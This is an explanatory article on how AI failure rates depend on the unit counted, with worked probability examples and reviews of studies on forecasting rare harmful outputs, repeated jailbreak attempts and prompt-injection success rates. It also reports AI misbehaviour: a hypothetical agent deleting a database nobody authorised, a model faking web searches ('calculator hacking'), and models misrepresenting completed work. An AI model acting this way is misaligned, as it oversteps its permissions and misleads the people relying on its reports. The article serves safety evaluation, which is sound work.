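# Units for AI failure rates: from the single response to the year of deployment

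## What a failure rate counts

An AI failure rate is the number of times an AI system did something wrong divided by the number of occasions on which it could have done so. Depending on the publication, an occasion can be a single reply, a whole conversation, one task given to an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line), one user's week of use, or a year of use by everyone. This choice can change the percentage by a factor of thousands for the same events.

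A hypothetical company gives 200 employees a coding agent for one week. They start 1,000 runs, each of which is one attempt by the agent at one task and takes about 40 actions, such as running a command or editing a file. In one run, the agent deletes a database that nobody had told it to touch. The company can correctly report a failure rate of 0.0025% (one action in 40,000), 0.1% (one run in 1,000), 0.5% (one employee in 200) or 100% (one week out of one).

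The numerator can change too. If the agent had deleted three databases in that run, one after another, the rate per action would triple, but the share of runs with an unauthorised deletion would stay at 0.1% because all three deletions happened in one run.

### Event, unit and exposure

The *failure event* is the outcome that the evaluator counts, and the evaluator must define it before counting starts. Epidemiologists do the same with what the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls a case definition, a uniform set of criteria for deciding who has a given disease.

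A good deal hangs on this. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 prompts from a safety benchmark to several language models, took 100 responses to each prompt, and had a judge label every response. If only harmful responses count as failures, Google's Gemma 3N E4B fails 5,361 times per 100,000 responses and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1,262 times, a ratio of about four to one. Once responses that should have been refusals count as well, the figures are 19,504 and 1,715, more than eleven to one. With gibberish added, GPT-OSS climbs to 7,821, Gemma stays put, and the ratio drops to two and a half. These are the same 9,000 responses per model each time. (They are also responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, so nobody should multiply these rates by the ordinary traffic of a chatbot.)

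The *unit of analysis* is whatever gets counted as failing or not failing, and the number of units is the denominator of the failure rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) represents failure as a function that returns 1 if an output contains a failure and 0 otherwise. An output may be one response or an agent's entire record of a task. The mathematics works for either, so the evaluator has to choose. If the unit is the entire record, a run with five forbidden commands counts as one failure.

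*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials, warns of "unit-of-analysis errors". In fertility trials a woman may go through several treatment cycles, and researchers sometimes divide by the number of cycles when they should divide by the number of women. Other trials treat both eyes of each patient and then count each eye separately. A patient's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial looks more precise than it is. It would be the same error to treat Broadwater's 9,000 responses as 9,000 separate pieces of evidence, since they come from only 90 prompts.

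AI evaluations do not always use the unit a reader would expect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and graded only that response. After the release of GPT-5.4, they measured "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at 35.2 per 100,000 responses. This rate cannot be used to tell how many conversations contain the misbehaviour, because a conversation with ten responses has ten opportunities for it.

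*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, uses a smaller unit still, the rubric component. Its judge scores each task on an average of 4.3 components, and anything below full marks on a component is a deduction. The benchmark reports deductions per 100 components, which makes tasks with long and short rubrics comparable. But when an output breaks the required format, every component of that run counts as a deduction, so a single formatting mistake is counted about four times. This is defensible as long as nobody reads the result as the share of tasks that went wrong.

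*Exposure* is the number of units that occur in the period of interest, and a failure rate does not include it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries a day. At one failure per million responses, a test of 1,000 responses will almost certainly find no failures, while a deployment that produces a billion responses a day will have about 1,000 failures daily.

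The table sets out the units that matter most for AI systems.

| Unit | What makes up one unit | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One checkable statement inside a response | How much of what the system asserts is false? |
| Response | One reply to one message | How often does a single answer go wrong? |
| Action | One command, edit or tool call by an agent | How often does a single step cause harm or exceed the agent's permissions? |
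| Conversation | Everything from the first message to the last | How often does someone who opens a chat meet a failure before leaving it? |
| Agent run | One attempt at one task, from start to stop | How often does a task that someone hands over involve a failure along the way? |
| User-week | One person's use over seven days | What share of users meet a failure in a week? |
| Deployment-year | One year of operation, all copies and users together | Will this happen at all in a year, and how many times? |

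Evaluators can observe thousands of units from most rows of this table, but not from the last, the deployment-year. A system has perhaps one or two deployment-years in total, and none before release, when a developer may want a figure. Evaluators therefore have to calculate any figure for a deployment-year from data on a smaller unit.

### Rate, expected count and probability of at least one failure

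The word "rate" can mean a proportion or a number of events per unit of time. Rothman's epidemiology textbook (2002) describes average risk as a proportion. If A of N people develop the disease during some period, the average risk is A/N, which lies between 0 and 1. Higgins and colleagues try to reserve "rate" for events per unit of measured time. Their example is 18 heart attacks in 314 person-years, or 0.057 per person-year. One patient can have two heart attacks, so this is not a proportion of patients, and for a common enough event it could exceed 1. Papers on AI use "rate" in both senses. Below, a rate is the number of failures per unit, with the unit named, and *p* is the probability that one unit fails.

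The *expected count* is the average number of failures over a given exposure. For *n* units that each fail with probability *p*, it is *np*. It has no upper limit. For example, 10 million responses at one failure per million give an expected count of 10.

The *probability of at least one failure* is the chance that the exposure contains any failure at all. It can never exceed 1, and it takes a little more work to get. One unit escapes failure with probability $1-p$. If the units are independent, meaning that the fate of one gives no information about the fate of another, the probabilities multiply, and all *n* units escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. Whatever remains is the chance of one failure or more:

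$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is useful on its own because it gives the chance of recording no failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) uses it to explain the absence of failures in some of its data. The study gave models tools that failed at random at various rates, and none of the 90 experimental conditions at the three lowest rates recorded a tool failure. The tools could still fail at those rates, but the experiment had too few trials to expect any failures.

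How far apart are *np* and the probability of at least one failure? Multiplying out the power gives

$$1-(1-p)^n = np-\frac{n(n-1)}{2}p^2+\dots$$

The first term is the expected count, and the rest corrects for overlap. A day with two failures adds two to the count but is only one day with a failure. When *np* is small, such days are so rare that the correction hardly matters. For rare failures, *np* is about 5% higher than the probability at *np* = 0.1, 27% higher at 0.5 and 58% higher at 1, and above 1 it cannot be a probability.

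The shortcut works well in an example from Williams and colleagues, who point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. Here *np* is 0.1, or 10%, and the full formula gives 9.5%, a difference too small to affect anyone's decision. Roughly nine out of ten such simulations would not show the failure.

Engineers who certify safety equipment face a similar choice. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* distinguishes equipment by how often it is needed. For a system that is seldom needed, the relevant measure is the probability that it is in a failed state when called on, and for one in frequent or constant use, it is how often the system fails. IEC 61508, the standard the paper discusses, suggests a dividing line at one demand per year. A public chatbot receives far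 more demands than that, which is a reason to count its failures. For a failure that must not happen even once, however, the probability of at least one is more useful than a count.

### One in a million, a million times

Let *p* be one in a million and let the system give a million responses a day. The expected count is exactly 1 per day. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is

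$$1-(1-0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63$$

Over a year of such days, about 134 would have no failures, 134 would have one, 67 would have two, and 29 would have three or more. The total would still be about 365 failures, an average of one per day. The system would have to give about 3 million responses for the chance of at least one failure to reach 95%.

An average of one failure per day is easily confused with one failure every day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confuses the two in a footnote. The paper argues that even rare unsafe behaviours will occur at the scale of a real deployment, and the footnote gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a probability ε of at least one in a million of producing a harmful output. According to the footnote, such a model would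 on average produce at least one harmful output each day, which it supports with the line $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx n\varepsilon=1$.

The sentence is right if "on average" refers to the expected count, but the formula is wrong. The approximation only works when *nε* is small, and the footnote applies it where *nε* is 1. With ε at one in a million, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 1. A probability of 1 would mean that every day has a harmful output, but more than a third of days would have none.

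The slip has little effect on the paper. Angell and colleagues mainly estimate the query-level probability, the chance that one sampled response to one fixed prompt is harmful, and those estimates don't depend on the footnote. Their general point also holds, because at a billion queries a day and the same ε, the expected count is 1,000 and a day with no failures is practically impossible. The confusion would matter more for a severe failure that a developer expects about once per deployment-year. Reporting that failure as certain would ignore a 37% chance that the year passes without one.

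### What the formula assumes

The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ rests on two assumptions. Every unit has the same *p*, and no unit's outcome depends on another's.

If $n$ independent units have different failure probabilities, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$. When all the probabilities are small, putting their average into the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^n$ gives nearly the same answer. The average must cover the units that occur in deployment, and a test set seldom has the same mix.

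Losing independence is worse. If a developer knows only that each unit fails with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure can lie anywhere from *p* to *np* (or to 1, if *np* exceeds 1). In the example above, that probability is one in a million if the day's million responses always fail or succeed together, and 1 if exactly one response fails every day, which is the only arrangement that would make the formula in the footnote true.

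The expected count is *np* whether or not the units depend on one another, because averages add either way. Even the all-or-nothing system, which has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a million failures, averages one failure per day. Broadwater multiplies query volume by failure probability to get expected failures and states that this assumes independent responses, but the calculation doesn't require that assumption. Independence affects how failures cluster, and therefore the probability of at least one failure and the error bars around an estimate of *p*.

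Which assumption fails depends on the conversion. Going from one prompt to a stream of traffic breaks the assumption of equal *p*, because prompts differ in how often they cause failures. Repeated samples of one prompt under fixed settings come closest to satisfying both assumptions, though Broadwater calls even this a practical approximation, since responses may share model state or quirks of the servers. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal breaks both. From responses to conversations, the problem is independence, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. From conversations to user-weeks, the problem is mostly equal *p*, since people use the same system for very different things. Both assumptions are doubtful when going from single actions to whole agent runs, because late steps may be riskier than early ones and a mistake at step 5 changes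 what the agent faces at step 6. From runs to a deployment-year, the main problem is again independence, because a single faulty update can affect every run at once.

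## From one prompt to many different prompts

Some prompts are far more dangerous than others. A request for a soup recipe will practically never get a harmful answer, while a cleverly worded request for weapon instructions might get one half the time. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ uses a single $p$, but it still holds exactly for such mixed traffic as long as every prompt is a *fresh draw*, meaning that it comes at random from the same pool of possible prompts, regardless of which prompts came before it.

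### Why the average is enough

Write $p(x)$ for the query-level probability of prompt $x$. Chance enters twice for each response: once when a user happens to send this prompt and not another, and again when the model samples its answer. Before anyone knows which prompt will arrive, the chance of a failure is the average of $p(x)$ over the pool, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs. Call this average $\bar p$. With $n$ independent draws,

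$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

and the expected count is $n\bar p$. How unequal the prompts are makes no difference to either.

Suppose one model has a query-level failure probability of one in a million on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Over a million fresh prompts, both have an expected count of 1 failure and a 63% chance of at least one, so counting failures would not tell them apart.

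This may seem to contradict the formula for units with different failure probabilities, $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$, which agrees with the average only approximately. But that formula is for a known list of prompts. If a list of a million prompts contains one that always causes a failure, at least one failure is certain. A random million may contain such a prompt once, several times or not at all, and the 37% chance of "not at all" brings the answer back to 63%. (Inequality between prompts does matter when someone sends the same prompt again and again, as the next section explains.)

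### How a small test gets the average wrong

So an evaluator only has to measure $\bar p$, but nearly all of $\bar p$ may come from prompts that are not in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a risky kind with a query-level probability of 50%, and every other prompt fails once in 10 million responses. Then

$$\bar p \approx 0.00001\times 0.5+0.0000001 = 0.0000051$$

or 5.1 failures per million responses, 98% of them from the risky kind. An evaluator takes 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic and samples each so many times that she knows its query-level probability exactly. There is a 99% chance that none of her prompts is risky, in which case she reports 0.1 per million, 51 times too low. In almost all the other cases she has one risky prompt and reports about 500 per million, 98 times too high. The average over many such tests would be correct, but no single test comes anywhere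 near 5.1.

If the deployment produces a million responses, the chance of at least one failure is 99.4%. The estimate from the usual test result would be 9.5%. Sampling the same 1,000 prompts even more often would not correct this estimate, because the evaluator has nothing more to learn from them.

### Multiplying by the number of queries

Broadwater goes from test to deployment in one step. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing borrows its name from engineers who heat or shake electronics so that faults appear sooner. Here the stress comes from repeated sampling and from higher "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The method averages the failure rates of the tested prompts and multiplies by the query volume $Q$:

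$$\text{expected failures}=Q\times\hat p$$

The multiplication is right, and repeated sampling shows which prompts fail only occasionally.

The paper also credits repeated sampling with revealing a difference between Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS that a smaller test misses. With three responses per prompt, Gemma scores 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scores 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt and the broadest definition of failure, Gemma fails two and a half times as often as GPT-OSS. But the number of responses per prompt cannot explain the change, because the expected average is the same for three responses as for 100. The scoring scale gives full marks for a safe answer and half marks for failing to refuse clearly. Applied to the shares of each label in the larger sample, it would give Gemma about 0.88 instead of 0.978, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

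What the formula leaves out is the mix of prompts. Broadwater used five prompts from each of 18 risk categories and gave every prompt equal weight, so $Q\times\hat p$ is the expected count for a deployment whose users send those kinds of prompts in those proportions. For any other deployment, the average is

$$\bar p=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of traffic in category $k$ and $p_k$ is the failure rate there. If one prompt in 1,000 resembled the benchmark and the rest never failed, Gemma's 19,504 expected failures per 100,000 responses would drop to about 20. Broadwater does say that the rates hold only for the conditions tested. And of course 90 prompts are very unlikely to include a kind that turns up once in 100,000.

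Figures from Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could not apply one correction factor to every benchmark result. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on that set with its rates in ChatGPT after release, both per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Challenging Prompts | ChatGPT traffic | Ratio |
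|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Extremism | 0 | 4.6 | none |

Both columns use the same unit, but the ratio varies by a factor of twenty. The problem of extremism would have appeared to be solved.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate failure probabilities for prompts that the test does not contain. A prompt can have a query-level probability well above zero without having produced a failure. If the highest probabilities in a test rise in a regular way as the test grows, one can estimate how high they will get in a much larger deployment.

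Jones and colleagues use three measures of deployment risk. The table shows each measure for two hypothetical models given a million fresh prompts. Both models average 5.1 failures per million responses. The first is equally likely to fail on every prompt, and the second is the model from the example above, for which a rare kind of prompt is risky.

| Measure | Definition | Equal prompts | Rare risky prompts |
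|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest query-level probability among the *n* prompts | 0.0005% | 50% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of prompts whose query-level probability exceeds a threshold, here 10% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure, with one response to each prompt | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Only aggregate risk is a probability of at least one failure, and it is the same for both models because they have the same average. Worst-query risk comes closer to measuring how well an attacker's best prompt would work, but it doesn't show how many such prompts there are.

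Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have query-level probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% reach $10^{-4}$. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent's magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. The extrapolation assumes that each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. The developer would forecast a worst-query risk of about 1.7% for a deployment of 100,000 prompts, although the highest probability in the test was around 0.01%.

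In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each query-level probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, they fit the straight line

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

to those ten points by least squares. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, which they convert back into a probability. For behaviour frequency they read the line the other way, from a threshold to the share of prompts above it. For aggregate risk they simulate a deployment, using the measured probabilities for ordinary prompts and the line for anything rarer than the test could contain.

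The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of $S$ is nearly a straight line at the highest values. The argument for choosing Gumbel is only an analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as training continues, because trying more prompts to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The method therefore needs to be tested on data.

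### What the forecasts got right

For the misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues split these prompts into small evaluation sets and much larger "deployment" sets, then used the evaluation sets to forecast results on the deployment sets. The evaluation and deployment prompts therefore came from the same distribution. They state this as an assumption and do not study what happens when the mix of prompts changes or when attackers adapt to the model.

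Most of the experiments also used a stand-in for harmful output. Estimating small probabilities by sampling would have required an enormous number of responses, so the researchers computed the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing dangerous information, or a keyword within that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model. The same information in other words doesn't count, so the probability of the sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful answer. The keyword version usually gives higher numbers, but it assumes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full responses and checked for the keyword anywhere in them. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, for deployments of up to 10,000 prompts.

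With the stand-ins, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were. A factor of ten is a generous target, since a forecast of 1% would count as correct if the true risk were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

The mean error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. (These figures would be easier to reconcile if the errors were in natural logarithms, but the paper specifies base 10.) For aggregate risk, the measure closest to what a developer wants to know, the mean error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

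The comparison method underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for the negative logarithms of the probabilities, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes a false alarm or sends auditors to the wrong place. Even the straight line's rate of about one dangerous underestimate in every three forecasts is high for a release decision.

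### When the riskiest prompts are a different kind

A straight line through the ten riskiest test prompts works only if the riskiest deployment prompts continue the same pattern. In the example with one risky prompt in 100,000, they don't. A test of 1,000 prompts would usually contain only harmless ones, so the line would show how risk varies among harmless prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this problem in real data in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. To illustrate a large error, they chose one split of the data for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The forecast from 250 test prompts to a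 deployment set only about eight times as large (2,050 prompts) was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Their mathematical analysis divides the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to push the forecast up for every model. Curvature in the tail can push it either way, and a rare, risky kind of prompt that is missing from the test pushes it down. This may explain why the forecasts in the Anthropic experiments were more often too high than too low. Those prompts all came from one generator with one set of instructions, so the test was less likely to miss a rare kind. A developer who expects real traffic to be more varied should not count on the same upward bias.

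Angell and colleagues report that they used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful prompts to reliably forecast worst-query risk on the other 70%. This was an easier test because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set. The prompts also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so if the split was over individual paraphrases, nearly every request appeared in both sets.

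An alternative to extrapolating is importance sampling, in which an evaluator deliberately oversamples risky prompts and then corrects for it. In the running example, she could draw half her test from the risky kind. Those prompts are then 50,000 times as common in the test as in deployment, so she gives each a weight of 1/50,000. With this weighting, 1,000 prompts are enough to recover an average close to 5.1 per million. But she has to recognise the risky kind beforehand and know how common it is.

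The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried this on small language models with artificial prompts. Each output was a single token (a word or part of a word) with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimate was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always return zero. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal values, but ARC notes that importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find a prompt that causes the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

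An estimate of a tail can also be precise without being a deployment rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts by using a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. It then looks for extreme behaviour, such as absurdly long replies, in stages. If a tenth of the prompts pass a first threshold, a tenth of prompts like those pass a higher one, and 30% of prompts like that second group pass the last, the probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3$, or 0.3%. This method needs as few as 200 evaluations. But the estimate depends on the second model, because a different model produces a different pool of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

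### Checks against real traffic

Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, which gave them a random sample of realistic prompts. After the model's release, they could compare their forecasts with what happened. Their method estimates the average failure rate directly instead of extrapolating a tail, and it assumes that the next deployment's prompts will resemble the last one's.

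Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three GPT-5-series releases, predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. That is impressive for rates as low as a few per 100,000 responses, but less so compared with the much simpler forecast that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that simpler forecast in 11 of 20 categories and had no overall advantage. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in eight.

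The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system rather than from a change in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The assumption of a shared prompt distribution was therefore fairly accurate, at least between these neighbouring releases.

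The average failure rate can still drift over time. For the typical category, failure rates varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during that time, so the cause is hard to identify. A developer who multiplies one week's rate by a year's traffic assumes that this variation cancels out.

Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in production. In 95% of cases, the predicted rate was within a factor of about eleven of the production rate. Errors in the six categories most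 closely tied to tool use, such as misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages.

Neither study tests a forecast for the rarest failures, which would almost certainly be missing from both the forecast and the production traffic sampled to check it.

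## From one attempt to repeated attempts

A user who dislikes an answer can ask for another, and an attacker who gets a refusal can send the same request again. Because the prompt is not a fresh draw, whatever made it safe or dangerous the first time is still there. Differences between prompts therefore start to matter, though they had no effect when every prompt was new.

The previous section compared two hypothetical models, one with a one-in-a-million chance of failure on every prompt and the other certain to fail on one prompt in a million. They were equally risky over a million fresh prompts, but their risks differ if someone picks a single prompt at random and sends it a million times. The first model still has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the second has a one-in-a-million chance, because it fails either every time or never on a given prompt.

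### What repetition adds

For one prompt with query-level probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. An evaluator usually wants the average of this over many prompts, or over many attack scenarios:

$$P_k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. It is tempting to average first and calculate $1-(1-\bar p)^k$ instead. That gives a number that is too high, or at best equal. The reason is Jensen's inequality: if a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. The curve $(1-p)^k$ does bend upwards, since its second derivative, $k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, is never negative. Therefore

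$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]\ge(1-\bar p)^k \quad\text{and}\quad P_k\le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The two sides are equal if $k=1$ or if every prompt has the same $p$. For two attempts, they differ by the variance of $p$ between prompts.

Suppose half of all prompts fail 20% of the time and the other half never fail, so that $\bar p$ is 10%. The chance of at least one failure in two attempts at the same prompt is 18%, compared with 19% if calculated from the average. Over 20 attempts, the true chance is 49%, compared with 88% from the average. Each refusal is evidence that the prompt belongs to the half that never fails. After ten refusals in a row, the chance of a failure on the eleventh attempt falls from 10% to about 2%.

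All this assumes that $p$ stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from refusals can exceed the supposed upper limit. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, and so on up to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 43%, compared with less than 10% if every attempt had a 1% chance. Rewording a request also changes $p$. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no adversarial intent can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a reworded request is partly a repeat of the same attempt and partly a new attempt with its own $p$.

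### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeating a request without rewording it. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks for getting around refusals. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. Another model judged every answer for harmfulness.

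| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with any harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer went from five to about 230. If every request had failed 1.6% of the time, 300 samples would have been enough to break 99% of them, yet a quarter held out for 10,000. (The comparison is a little rough, because a greedy answer is not a random sample. A request can have a harmless greedy answer and still fail on a third of the samples.)

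The ranking of models also changes with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gives them to more. Rankings can reverse like this whenever models differ in how their risk is spread across requests. For example, if one model fails 0.1% of the time on every request and another fails 5% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the others, the second fails five times as often on a single attempt. After 1,000 attempts per request, the second has failed at least once on 10% of requests, and the first on 63%.

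A count of "at least one harmful answer" also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, then 63% of requests that drew only harmless answers would appear to fail after 10,000 samples. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is much lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, reporting a figure for 10,000 samples requires a far more accurate judge than reporting a figure for one.

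Sampling 313 requests 10,000 times each also requires over three million answers per model. The paper's main contribution is a more efficient way to estimate each request's $p$. The researchers apply importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They shift the model's internal activations so that it complies more readily, sample from this altered model, and reweight the results. On their benchmarks, this matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With an estimate of $p$ for every request, an evaluator can calculate $P_k$ for any number of attempts. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

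### Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

For agents, the best-documented repeated attempts are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

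If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% and 99%. The first prediction is fairly close but the second is far too high, as one would expect if the chance varies a lot between scenarios.

To see how much the scenarios must differ, suppose that 63% of them fail at 7.5% per attempt and the other 37% never fail. This mixture gives 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, within half a percentage point of all three measurements. Other mixtures also fit. In the last column below, every scenario can fail, 60% of them at 7.8% per attempt and the other 40% at a hundredth of that rate.

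| Attempts | Measured | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% at 7.5%, rest never | 60% at 7.8%, rest at 0.078% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | | over 99.9% | 63.0% | 81.7% |
| 10,000 | | over 99.9% | 63.0% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns are indistinguishable up to 100 attempts, but beyond that they describe very different products. In one, attacks never succeed in more than a third of scenarios, while in the other, those scenarios just take more attempts. The published figures therefore do not support any forecast for 1,000 attempts, and it would be a mistake to read 63% as a ceiling.

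### Newer models, smaller numbers

Anthropic has since dropped ART because its models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing published with the model, it uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark instead. Gray Swan built IPI with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

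| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three are below the prediction, as Jensen's inequality requires when $p$ is constant within a scenario. The shortfall is largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weaknesses therefore seem to be the most concentrated of the three. This changes the comparison between the models: Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on one attempt and 10 times within fifteen. (Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while the rival models ran on public services that may have had some.)

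According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card.

The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different scenarios and different attacks, so they don't show that the risk fell by a factor of more than 20. The IPI figures also cannot extend much beyond 15 attempts, because 1,130 attacks make only about 40 per scenario.

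### What counts as an attempt

Five tests in Anthropic's publications and one public competition all report an "attack success rate", with at least four different meanings of an attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| ART | One attack from a collection that had worked on several models | 1, 10 or 100 |
| IPI | One attack from a similar collection, with new scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 |
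| Shade (coding and computer use) | One try by an automated attacker that improves with practice | 200 |
| Browser test of Opus 4.5 | One attack that the agent actually came across | Up to 100 |
| Browser test of Opus 5 | One attack by a professional red-teamer, which the agent always sees | 10 |
| Public competition | One chat between a participant and a model | No fixed number |

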